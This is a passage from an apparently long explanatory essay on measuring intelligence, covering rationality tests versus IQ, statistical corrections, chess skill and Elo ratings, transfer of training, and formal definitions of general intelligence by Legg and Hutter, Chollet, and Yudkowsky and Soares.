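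The peculiarities of each subtest largely cancel out in the total, while what the subtests share with IQ accumulates. So a person's IQ may predict well how many of 20 different tricks she will fall for, even if it poorly predicts whether she will fall for any particular one.

Ritchie is right that the battery as a whole overlaps heavily with intelligence. But a total score can correlate strongly with IQ even if some of its components don't, so this overlap doesn't show that intelligence tests capture myside bias.

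### Why unreliable tests hide a correlation

Another reason for the low correlations is that many tests of rationality are unreliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between people rather than luck, such as a lucky guess or a misread question. Luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on another, so it dilutes the correlation between them. Spearman's correction, still the usual one, is

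corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In one of their rationality tests, Burgoyne and his colleagues measured whether people ignore the base rate when a description fits a stereotype. For instance, participants learned that a group contains 996 women and 4 men, then read about a randomly chosen member who sounds stereotypically male. Scores on this test correlated at 0.33 with Raven's matrices. The reliability was only 0.46 for the rationality test and 0.81 for Raven's matrices, so the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.33 / √(0.46 × 0.81), or 0.54.

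Reliability can be much lower than this. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) reports that an early sunk-cost test with only two questions (the adult version has ten) had estimated reliabilities of 0.03 and 0.13 in two samples. At a reliability of 0.13, a test can't be expected to correlate with anything at more than √0.13, or about 0.36, even if the trait it measures is identical to intelligence. A low correlation between such a test and IQ is therefore poor evidence that rationality and intelligence are different.

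The corrected figure estimates how closely the underlying traits are related. An employer who wants to know how well one test score predicts another should use the uncorrected figure, because she has only the imperfect scores.

### A correlation of about 0.5

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave ten cognitive tests and four rationality tests to 331 people aged 18 to 35, about half of whom had never been to college. They used latent variables, which are estimates of what several tests have in common. This largely removes the effect of unreliability, because luck on one test is not shared with the others. General intelligence and rationality correlated at 0.54, so they shared about 29% of their variance. A model that treated them as the same thing fitted the data significantly worse.

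The rationality tests also had something in common beyond general intelligence, though the researchers concede that this may partly be the format of the questions. Their rationality factor was mostly about probability. It accounted for 74% of the variance on problems like the one about Linda, in which people judge that a woman who sounds like a feminist is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. It accounted for only 11% on a test of whether people look for evidence that could prove a rule false. That test was extremely hard. People averaged 0.74 correct answers out of 10, when choosing two of the four cards at random would have been right about one time in six.

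The fourth test, which the researchers left out of the factor, is a bigger problem for measuring rationality as one thing. It contained medical problems like the one about the virus, and people who did better on the other tests gave answers further from the truth on this one. The scoring method might explain some of this. In one problem the right answer was 67%, so someone who ignored the base rate and said 99.5% would be further off than someone who guessed 50%. But the researchers found much the same pattern when they scored the test in other ways.

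Burgoyne and colleagues also tested Stanovich's idea that overriding automatic responses matters for rationality. In one of their tests of attention control, an asterisk flashes on one side of the screen and people must look the other way to catch a letter. Attention control correlated with rationality at 0.49. After they controlled for it, the correlation between rationality and fluid reasoning fell from 0.56 to 0.32, so the ability to override a response seems to explain part of the link between fluid reasoning and rationality. The evidence on disposition is weaker. In an earlier study they cite, questionnaires about thinking style explained only another 3% of the variance in rationality after controlling for scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

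If the correlation between IQ and rational thinking is 0.5 and scores follow the bell curve, someone with an IQ of 130 has about a 12% chance of being below average in rational thinking. The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and for IQ it is 15 points, so her IQ is two standard deviations above average. Her expected score for rational thinking is 0.5 × 2, or one standard deviation above average. Among people with her IQ, scores for rational thinking vary less than in the whole population, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87. To be below average, she has to score more than 1 / 0.87, or about 1.15, of these smaller standard deviations below her expected score. She has the same 12% chance of being at least as far above average in rational thinking as she is in IQ.

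| Correlation between IQ and rational thinking | Expected rational thinking at an IQ of 130, in standard deviations above average | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.5% |

If we define dysrationalia as below-average rational thinking in someone with an IQ of 130, about one in eight people with that IQ would have it if IQ and rational thinking correlate at 0.5. At 0.7, close to the figure for the whole CART, one in 40 would. Ritchie and Stanovich could both accept that such people exist but would disagree about how much attention psychologists should give them.

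### Do decision tests predict how people's lives go?

If tests of decision-making predict bad outcomes better than IQ alone does, they are useful no matter how much they overlap with it. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff investigated this in 2007 with 360 adults in Pittsburgh. Their test of decision-making competence includes problems like the one about the ring. It also checks whether people are overconfident, whether rewording an option changes their choices, and whether they can apply a stated rule, such as picking the DVD player with the highest average rating from a table. The participants also reported which of 41 bad outcomes, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy, they had experienced in the past ten years.

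Scores on a test of decision-making competence correlated at 0.61 with Raven's matrices and at 0.50 with reading comprehension, according to *Adult Decision Making Competence*, a summary of the test by the UBC Sauder business school. The scores correlated at 0.29 with avoiding bad outcomes. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues say that the relationship with outcomes remained after they controlled for both cognitive tests and for social and economic circumstances.

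A later analysis of the same people, *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015), looked at each outcome separately. People with better decision-making scores were less likely to report 33 of the 41 outcomes. After allowing for age and socio-economic status, it suggested that good decision-making could do the most to prevent evictions, foreclosures, school suspensions, repeated speeding tickets and quitting a job within a week. But people with better scores were more likely to have had over $5,000 of credit card debt. The analysis did not control for cognitive ability.

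Studies of younger people had similar results. Among 110 men aged 19, those with higher scores reported less delinquency, less cannabis use and less early sexual activity, even after the researchers controlled for two measures of cognitive ability. Parker and colleagues later compared 146 people's scores at 19 and 30. They found that the two sets correlated after they controlled for cognitive ability, so the tests seem to measure something fairly stable.

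These results are weaker evidence for a separate ability than they look. Every cognitive test measures cognitive ability imperfectly, so holding test scores constant does not hold ability constant. Suppose that the decision test measured only g and chance, that Raven's matrices correlated with g at 0.8, and that all the correlations in the Pittsburgh study arose through g. After holding Raven's and reading comprehension constant, decision-making competence would still correlate with avoiding bad outcomes at about 0.11. With 360 people, a correlation of that size would probably be statistically significant. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need better measures of g, or latent variables like the ones Burgoyne and colleagues used.

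*General Mental Ability and Decision-Making Competence* (2019) goes further, concluding that scores on the adult test are "largely indistinguishable from g". It still treats decision-making competence as different from g in theory, and recommends that researchers regard it as an acquired skill.

Comparisons between age groups offer some support for that view. Older adults do worse than younger ones at applying decision rules, as expected from the decline of fluid reasoning with age, but they do better at ignoring sunk costs. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues suggest that experience has taught them to worry less about losses. Teaching seems to help too. In one study, high-school students whose history course emphasised decision-making principles improved in decision-making competence and history. But in another, training in core cognitive abilities also improved decision-making compared with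 a control group, so general ability may well contribute to the skill.

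## How far does general ability carry into a particular skill?

General ability may help people make good decisions, but experience and teaching seem to help too. Any skill could depend on the same mixture. Psychologists have studied this mixture most in chess, a purely intellectual game in which ratings measure players' skill.

### What a chess master remembers

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner chess positions for about five seconds, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others.

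A better memory alone should have helped the master recall more of the random positions too. Chase and Simon concluded that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", such as a castled king behind its pawns, which a beginner has to remember piece by piece. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) argues that experts know tens of thousands of chunks, and that this knowledge is so specific to chess that it hardly helps with anything else.

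Later evidence is slightly less clear. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, players' ratings correlated with the size of the largest chunks they remembered from game positions, but not significantly with the size of the largest chunks from random positions. But the researchers also compared the two kinds of position directly and found no significant difference in how much skill mattered.

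Chase and Simon's experiment doesn't show how the master learned so many chunks. Someone with high general ability might learn them faster.

### Cognitive ability and chess skill

Anders Ericsson argued that expertise comes mainly from long, deliberate practice. In 2007, he and two colleagues claimed that IQ does not correlate with expert performance in chess, music, sports or medicine. He thought general ability helps beginners, but that experts acquire specialised ways of thinking that make it unnecessary.

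*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, and at between 0.22 and 0.25 with acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed. Each of these abilities accounted for about 6% of the variation in chess skill. At a correlation of 0.24, a chess player who reasons better than the average player has a 58% chance of being better than average at chess.

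The correlation between chess skill and full IQ scores was only 0.10, which was not statistically significant. But that estimate used just six results, one of which was a correlation of −0.51 in a group of elite young players. Without that group, the correlation rises to 0.24. The type of ability also matters. Numerical ability correlated with chess skill at 0.35 and visuospatial ability at only 0.13, which may seem surprising for a game about pieces on a board.

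Studies of chess players give some support to Ericsson's claim that ability matters less among experts. Fluid reasoning correlated with chess skill at 0.32 among players without an official ranking and 0.14 among ranked players, and at 0.32 among young people and 0.11 among adults. But all the adults were ranked and most of the young people were not, so either age or skill could explain the differences. Researchers also used ratings to measure the skill of ranked players, but nearly always used a chess test for unranked players.

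### How selection shrinks a correlation

Another reason for the low correlation among ranked players is that they resemble one another in skill. Suppose that an ability test correlates at 0.5 with performance in some job across the whole population, and a firm hires only people with high scores. The correlation among the people it hires is

r among those hired = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

where r is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the standard deviation of the scores of those hired divided by that of the whole population. If the firm hires from the top half and scores follow the bell curve, u is 0.60 and the correlation falls to 0.33. If it hires from the top tenth, u is 0.41 and the correlation falls to 0.23.

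Ability makes just as much difference to the work as before. But the people at the firm now differ less in ability, so differences in effort, experience and luck account for more of the variation in their performance. Psychologists call this range restriction.

The formula also applies to groups with a narrow range of skill. Burgoyne and colleagues report that ratings in the ranked samples had an average standard deviation of 148 points, compared with 200 for the rating system as a whole. The ratio of the two, u, is 0.74, so a correlation of 0.19 across the full range would shrink to the observed 0.14. Range restriction therefore explains some of the gap between 0.14 and 0.32, but apparently not most of it.

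### Ability tests and job performance

Most research on whether ability tests predict performance comes from ordinary jobs. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, which made ability tests one of the best ways to choose employees. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31.

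Most of the disagreement is about how to correct for range restriction. In a *predictive* study, researchers test applicants and later measure how well those who were hired perform. They can compare the spread of scores among all applicants with the spread among those hired to estimate what the correlation would have been if the firm had hired everyone. In a *concurrent* study, researchers test people who already work at the firm, and usually have no scores for rejected applicants.

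Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that about 80% of the studies were concurrent, but earlier researchers applied the correction from predictive studies to all of them. This makes the estimate too high if the firms in the concurrent studies had hired people for reasons other than their test scores. Suppose employees' scores in predictive studies are two-thirds as spread out as applicants' scores. The standard correction would then turn an observed correlation of 0.25 into 0.36. But if a firm chose its staff by interview, their test scores may be nearly as varied as the applicants', and the right answer would be close to 0.25.

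In reply, Oh, Le and Roth said that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but say it does so only when a firm hires a tenth of its applicants or fewer, using a method that correlates above 0.70 with the ability test. They find it implausible that the average firm in these studies hired this way. This seems a convincing reason to reject the old correction. But they make no correction when they can't estimate its size, so 0.31 is more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

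Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the lower estimates but thinks it dubious to use corrected figures for choosing employees at all.

The data behind the 1998 estimate were also at least 50 years old. A newer analysis by Griebe and colleagues, which Sackett and colleagues cite, covers 113 studies from this century. The average correlation was 0.16 before corrections and 0.23 after. Griebe and colleagues suggest that ability now matters less because fewer people work in manufacturing and because employers judge people partly on teamwork and helpfulness.

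| Estimate | Correlation | Share of variation in performance | Chance that someone above average on the test is an above-average worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| Griebe and colleagues, studies from this century | 0.23 | 5% | 57% |

These are averages, and the correlation varies by setting. Sackett and colleagues estimate that it is below 0.13 in a tenth of settings, and their figures imply that it is above about 0.49 in another tenth.

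On current estimates, job-specific measures predict performance better than general ability does. Structured interviews correlate with performance at 0.42 and tests of job knowledge at 0.40. Adding an ability test to five other measures raises the combined correlation from 0.56 to 0.61, compared with a rise from 0.46 to 0.66 on the older estimates.

But an employer can't give a job knowledge test to people who haven't learned the job. Ability tests are more useful in that case. Sackett and colleagues say these tests remain the best available predictor of how well people do in long and expensive training, although nobody has rechecked those correlations for the same error.

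General ability may matter more for learning a skill than for using it afterwards. That would fit the higher correlations between ability and skill among young and unranked chess players. But Burgoyne and colleagues cite several studies in which ability tests predicted the performance of experienced workers as well as that of new ones. They suggest that experts may be able to do without much general ability in chess, but not in faster-changing tasks such as sight-reading music.

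### Does learning one skill improve the others?

If general ability helps people learn chess, learning chess might also improve general ability. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on cognitive tests, which would be 7.5 points on the IQ scale. That could be because chess makes people cleverer, or because clever people are more likely to take it up and stick with it.

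Researchers test for far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks only loosely related to the training, by teaching chess to one group of children and comparing them with a control group. If the control group carries on as usual, the chess group may improve on the tests just because the children expect to, or because a new activity is exciting. An *active* control group does some other new activity, which makes the comparison fairer.

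Sala and Gobet combined the results of such experiments on chess, music and working memory training. The figures are differences between the trained children and the control groups, in standard deviations.

| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

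The wider benefits of music and working memory training almost disappear when the control group does another activity. But working memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even compared with these active controls. The improvement seems mostly limited to tasks similar to those people practised.

Later analyses found similar results. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, added video games and exercise games, and covered adults as well as children. They found an average far transfer of zero after allowing for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, also found effects near zero in 50 studies of a commercial memory programme. *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults* is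 slightly more favourable, with small, lasting gains on working memory tasks and a very small, marginally significant gain in reasoning.

Not everyone accepts this conclusion. A group of 48 researchers argued in 2019 that each type of training is different and should have its own pattern of effects, so an overall average could hide a programme that works. Gobet and Sala reply in *Cognitive training* that the results vary no more than expected by chance. Most of the experiments were small, with a median of about 20 people per group, so some would look like successes even if no programme worked. Their reply is strong for working memory training, which researchers have tested many times, but weaker for chess, because few chess studies had active control groups.

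These results bear on whether general ability is a common cause of test scores. If working memory were the common cause and the training increased it, reasoning should have improved too. But people may have learned better ways to do memory tasks without increasing their underlying capacity, as seems to happen when people practise memorising digits. The failure of far transfer therefore suggests that practice is a poor way to raise general ability, but such an ability may still exist.

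### Can one number sum up skill at chess?

Chess is itself a collection of skills. One player may know openings very well while another is better at endgames, so a single rating could be misleading even within the game.

The usual rating is the Elo rating, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. The International Chess Federation has used it since 1971. A player's expected score against an opponent, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, is

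E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. To find the gap that gives the weaker player 0.4, rearrange the formula:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 70 points

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − E), where E is the player's expected score and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. Suppose K is 20 and someone rated 2330 plays someone rated 2400. Her expected score is about 0.4, so she gains about 12 points if she wins and loses about 8 if she loses. If she wins 40% of such games and none are drawn, her rating stays about the same on average.

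The formula also predicts results between people who have never played each other. If Anna has an expected score of 0.6 against Ben, and Ben has 0.6 against Carl, then Anna is about 140 points above Carl and should score 0.69 against him, a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about advanced AI, discusses what such a rating means in his story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (November 2025). Mr Humman, a small-town chess player, thinks he has a 40% chance of beating a visiting International Master. Another character, Tessa, points out that he would need a rating of about 2330 for that, which he doesn't have. Humman replies that one number can't describe his play, because some players are good at forks (attacking two pieces at once) and others at building pawn positions. He says nobody has a little engine in his head that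 runs on a single number.

Tessa agrees that there is no such engine but says the rating doesn't need one. It works because if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. She imagines comparing the moves that two players would make in every possible position. If the same player would make the better move in 90% of them, that player will usually win, and a single number for each player will predict this well.

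Tessa's argument treats a rating like socioeconomic status or the general factor in Thomson's model, as something that can be a useful index even if it doesn't cause anything. The arrows mostly agree for chess players, though she says this didn't have to be true.

Her picture assumes that one move is better than another whoever the opponent is. This makes sense against a perfect opponent, because every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and a move is a mistake if it makes the result worse. But imperfect opponents differ, so a risky trap might work very well against an impatient one and badly against a careful one.

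### Players who beat each other in a circle

Skill is *transitive* to the extent that if Anna beats Ben and Ben beats Carl, Anna also beats Carl. It is *cyclic* to the extent that players can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The Elo formula can represent only the transitive part. Suppose Anna wins 70% of her games against Ben, Ben wins 70% against Carl, and Carl wins 70% against Anna. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half their games, so their ratings will end up about equal. The formula will then predict an even match between any two of them, even though one is a clear favourite. The ratings could still correctly predict that all three will usually beat a beginner.

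Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that how often this happens depends on the level of play. They picture a game as an upright spinning top, where height represents transitive strength and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in circles. The top is widest somewhere in the middle, and narrows upwards because there are fewer ways to play extremely well and downwards because few strategies lose to nearly all the others.

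The researchers tested this on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, a tiny version of Go and the computer game StarCraft II. For most of the games, they made about 1,000 artificial players by varying how far the programs looked ahead, and included some that tried to lose. They then sorted the players into layers. The top layer contains the players in a mixture that no single player can beat on average. To find each subsequent layer, they removed the players already sorted and repeated the process. In a purely transitive game, each layer contains one player, while rock, paper and scissors would all be in the same layer. In all nine games, the layers were largest in the middle and smaller towards the top and bottom.

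Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go has a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. But the proof uses strategies that no sensible person would play, in which players identify each other's strategies from where they put their first stones, then win or lose on purpose.

Records of games between people are better evidence about ordinary players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same spinning-top shape in games from two chess websites, both when the researchers measured layers and when they counted cycles of three. *JiangJun* (2023), which uses over 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, also reports that play is most cyclic at middling strength.

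In some games, the circles of strategies in which each beats the next get larger as play improves. In Blotto, two players secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields. Whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. With six soldiers and three battlefields, 4-2-0 beats 2-0-4, which beats 0-4-2, which beats 4-2-0. The circles grow because a strong player has to mix more and more strategies to stay unpredictable. A rating would therefore be much less informative about the best Blotto strategies than about the best chess players.

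Circles also make it harder to tell whether a player is improving. In one simulation, Czarnecki and colleagues kept a group of strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the group on average. In small groups, each newcomer won, but play went round in circles and never reached the highest level. Once the groups were large enough to cover the different styles, nearly all of them reached the best strategies. In a purely transitive game, which has no circles, a group of one was enough.

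The spinning top suggests that Mr Humman is partly right about chess. Players of similar strength can have different weaknesses, and one may regularly beat another with the same rating. But these differences matter most among middling players and least at the top, where he claims they make comparison pointless. They also help an amateur little against an International Master rated several hundred points higher. With a gap of 400 points, the Elo formula gives the amateur an expected score of about 0.09 per game.

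## Can general intelligence be defined for any agent, not only for humans?

An IQ score compares a person with other people, and an Elo rating compares a chess player with other players. Neither is much use for comparing a person with an octopus or a computer program. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) sought an absolute measure, partly because machines differ so much in performance and keep improving. They looked for what informal definitions of intelligence have in common, defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed that definition as a formula.

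### Legg and Hutter's formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The agent, π, can be any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. A program, a dog or a person pressing buttons could be one. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. For example, an environment might repeatedly toss two coins and reward the agent for guessing how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. A good agent would also notice if they were biased and change its guess.

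V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. Legg and Hutter's sum, Υ (upsilon), covers every environment that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward can't exceed 1.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and gives 58 for the fifth. Agents that expect simple patterns do better on average under Legg and Hutter's weights.

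Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It plays chess superbly but can't do anything else, and chess has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude program that just records which actions brought rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter aren't sure how well a human would do, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

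AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every environment that could have produced its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but can't be used directly as a test. Legg and Veness say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that turning the formula into a practical test is not straightforward.

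### Ability, rationality and skill in one number

The formula measures only the reward that an agent gets. An agent might lose at roulette because it can't work out the odds, because it knows the odds and bets anyway, or because it has never seen the game before. These are failures of ability, rationality and skill, respectively, but they all lower V in the same way.

An agent can also score badly because it wants something other than the reward. If the reward is money, a mathematician who plays roulette because she values an exciting evening more than her savings will score as badly as someone who plays because he misunderstands the game.

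The formula doesn't require an agent to learn. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that a program could use a giant table of what AIXI would do in every situation during its first steps. If the rewards after those steps are small enough, the program will score almost as high as AIXI. Legg and Hutter accept such results because they care only about how well an agent performs across many environments, not how it works inside.

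Averaging performance over many environments separates intelligence from luck. Suppose a man offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and you get each note if you say yes. After twelve notes you would sensibly say yes again, but he shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Someone who didn't notice the pattern might say no and survive, but she would do worse in most of the simple environments that start the same way, so her average would be lower.

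### Changing the weights can reverse the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments: a maze, a card game and a negotiation. Agent A is very good at the maze and bad at the other two, while agent B is fairly good at everything except the maze. The table shows their rewards and their total scores under two sets of weights.

| | Maze | Card game | Negotiation | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
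|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4125 | 0.5625 |

A is more intelligent under the first set of weights and B under the second, although neither agent has changed. A scores higher whenever the maze has more than 5/11 of the total weight.

Legg and Hutter's weights come from the lengths of programs rather than from anyone's opinion, which seems to avoid this problem, but the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for mazes can describe a maze in a few bits. To measure K, we therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and determines how long each description is.

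A theorem limits how much this choice matters. Any such machine can imitate any other with the help of a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of the translator to any description. That addition is relatively small if the descriptions are millions of bits long and the translator is a few hundred. But each extra bit halves a task's weight, so even small changes in length can matter a lot. In the example, the maze and the negotiation swap weights if the maze's description grows from one bit to three and the negotiation's shrinks from three bits to one.

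Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter proved that without such a restriction the score is "entirely subjective". For example, AIXI built with one reference machine will start with a particular action. An environment could give no reward to agents that start with that action and the maximum reward to all others, and some other reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Similarly, with the right choice of reference machine, any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum.

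Leike and Hutter call such a machine unnatural, but researchers haven't found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They could require that a short program be enough to translate between any acceptable machine and a standard one, but then they would have to choose the standard. The formula therefore specifies how to combine scores from different environments, but people still have to decide which environments matter, as they do when they choose the subtests of an IQ test.

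### No free lunch

A definition of general intelligence has to give some problems more weight than others, because all agents have the same average performance when every possible problem counts equally. This is roughly the no-free-lunch theorem.

Suppose the first nine digits of a ten-digit binary sequence are all 1, and you have to guess the last. Only two of the 1,024 possible sequences start with nine 1s, one ending in 1 and the other in 0. If all 1,024 are equally likely, the last digit has a half chance of being 1, and the first nine don't help you predict it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a general version, in which a learner choosing between n possible answers gets (n − 1)/n of the unseen cases wrong on average, the same as by guessing at random.

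Real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems, so the theorem doesn't establish that general-purpose learning is impossible, though some people use it to argue this. Most of the 1,024 binary sequences of length ten look like coin tosses, whereas the temperature outside usually resembles the temperature a minute ago. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure, and that a learner's failures on problems it never meets don't matter. Legg and Hutter's weights favor sequences with shorter programs. If the program for ten 1s is three bits shorter than the program for nine 1s and a 0, these weights make another 1 eight times as likely as a 0.

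*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that anything is equally possible absurd for real situations, though it admits that we can't justify expecting patterns to continue by saying they always have. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but doesn't accept Occam's razor as a reason for how they weight those environments.

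I think the theorem rules out an agent that is good at every possible problem, but we can infer little from it about how general an agent can be in our world. Real problems may share enough structure for one method to handle most of them, or each kind may need its own method.

### How efficiently an agent learns

An agent can also do well because it starts with the right knowledge. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about roads. Google's self-driving system would be a much better driver, though worse at nearly everything else.

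In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet tries to separate intelligence from prior knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its practice, and how far the tasks require it to go beyond that practice. The definition is always relative to a particular range of tasks.

Chollet thinks developers can increase a system's skill in two ways without making it more intelligent. They can write the solution into the program, as with Deep Blue, or they can give it enormous amounts of practice. With unlimited data, a program could master any video game by storing millions of game situations with a good move for each and looking up the nearest match. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had 45,000 years of practice and beat top human players. Yet it could play only a restricted version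 of the game, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of the public getting access.

His formal model therefore has two parts, an intelligent system and the "skill programs" it produces. After the system practises a task and produces a skill program, testers see how well that program handles new situations. Deep Blue is a skill program, and the intelligence that produced it belonged to its engineers.

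Chollet also gives up on measuring every agent on a single scale. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and throw well too, so there would be a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. So a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and Chollet chooses tasks that matter to humans. To compare people and machines fairly, he wants tests that need only the knowledge babies seem to be born with, such as that objects don't suddenly vanish.

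*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the ARC puzzles he designed for this purpose may end up measuring how good a system is at one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) praises the definition but expresses doubt that everything we ordinarily mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

Chollet's definition is also hard to apply to a model trained on much of the internet, because nobody knows how much of that training should count as practice for a new puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of moves a system needs to solve a new game, compared with humans. Moves are easy to count, but this measure leaves out any earlier practice on similar games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that efficiency can differ more than a thousandfold between systems with similar results.

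Legg and Hutter argue that using resources efficiently is not part of intelligence. They say we wouldn't call a rat more intelligent than a person just because it could learn and solve problems equally well with a smaller brain. But their formula gives higher scores to agents that learn from less data, because those agents start collecting rewards sooner.

### General does not mean human-level

A looser account defines general intelligence as the capacity to learn many different domains and to make plans that combine them. It starts from the difference between humans and other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while people have learned to build both and to do many other things that evolution never prepared them for.

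This claim is about the range of subjects an agent can learn, not how well it performs in them. A machine might be able to learn as many subjects as a person but be worse at all of them, perhaps because it lacks our evolved talents for moving around and understanding one another. Another machine might outperform people at many tasks but be unable to learn a new one. So "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" could turn out to be different things.

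A general learner also doesn't have to solve every problem. For example, cryptographers use functions that turn a text into a short code from which, as far as anyone knows, nobody can recover the text. A tiny program that has the text stored can give the answer when a much more capable mind can't. Humans are still more general than bees, even though they can't solve problems like this.

The account doesn't cover how closely different skills are related. Anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one, but playing perfect noughts and crosses doesn't bring a program any closer to being able to drive. The wide range of things people can do suggests that many human skills depend on some of the same underlying abilities, though it doesn't show how many there are.

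### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, define intelligence by two kinds of work it does, predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares an intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster on a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both produce motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts prices, and the program Stockfish steers chess games towards checkmate. This definition doesn't require intelligent things to share any internal mechanism.

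Yudkowsky and Soares think prediction has an objective standard of success. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 80%. If her score is just the probability she gave to what actually happened, an honest forecast earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, but claiming to be certain of rain earns 0.8. If her score is the logarithm of that probability, honesty is the best policy:

| Stated chance of rain | Average score if the true chance is 80% |
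|---|---|
| 70% | −0.53 |
| 80% | −0.50 |
| 90% | −0.54 |
| 100% | −∞ |

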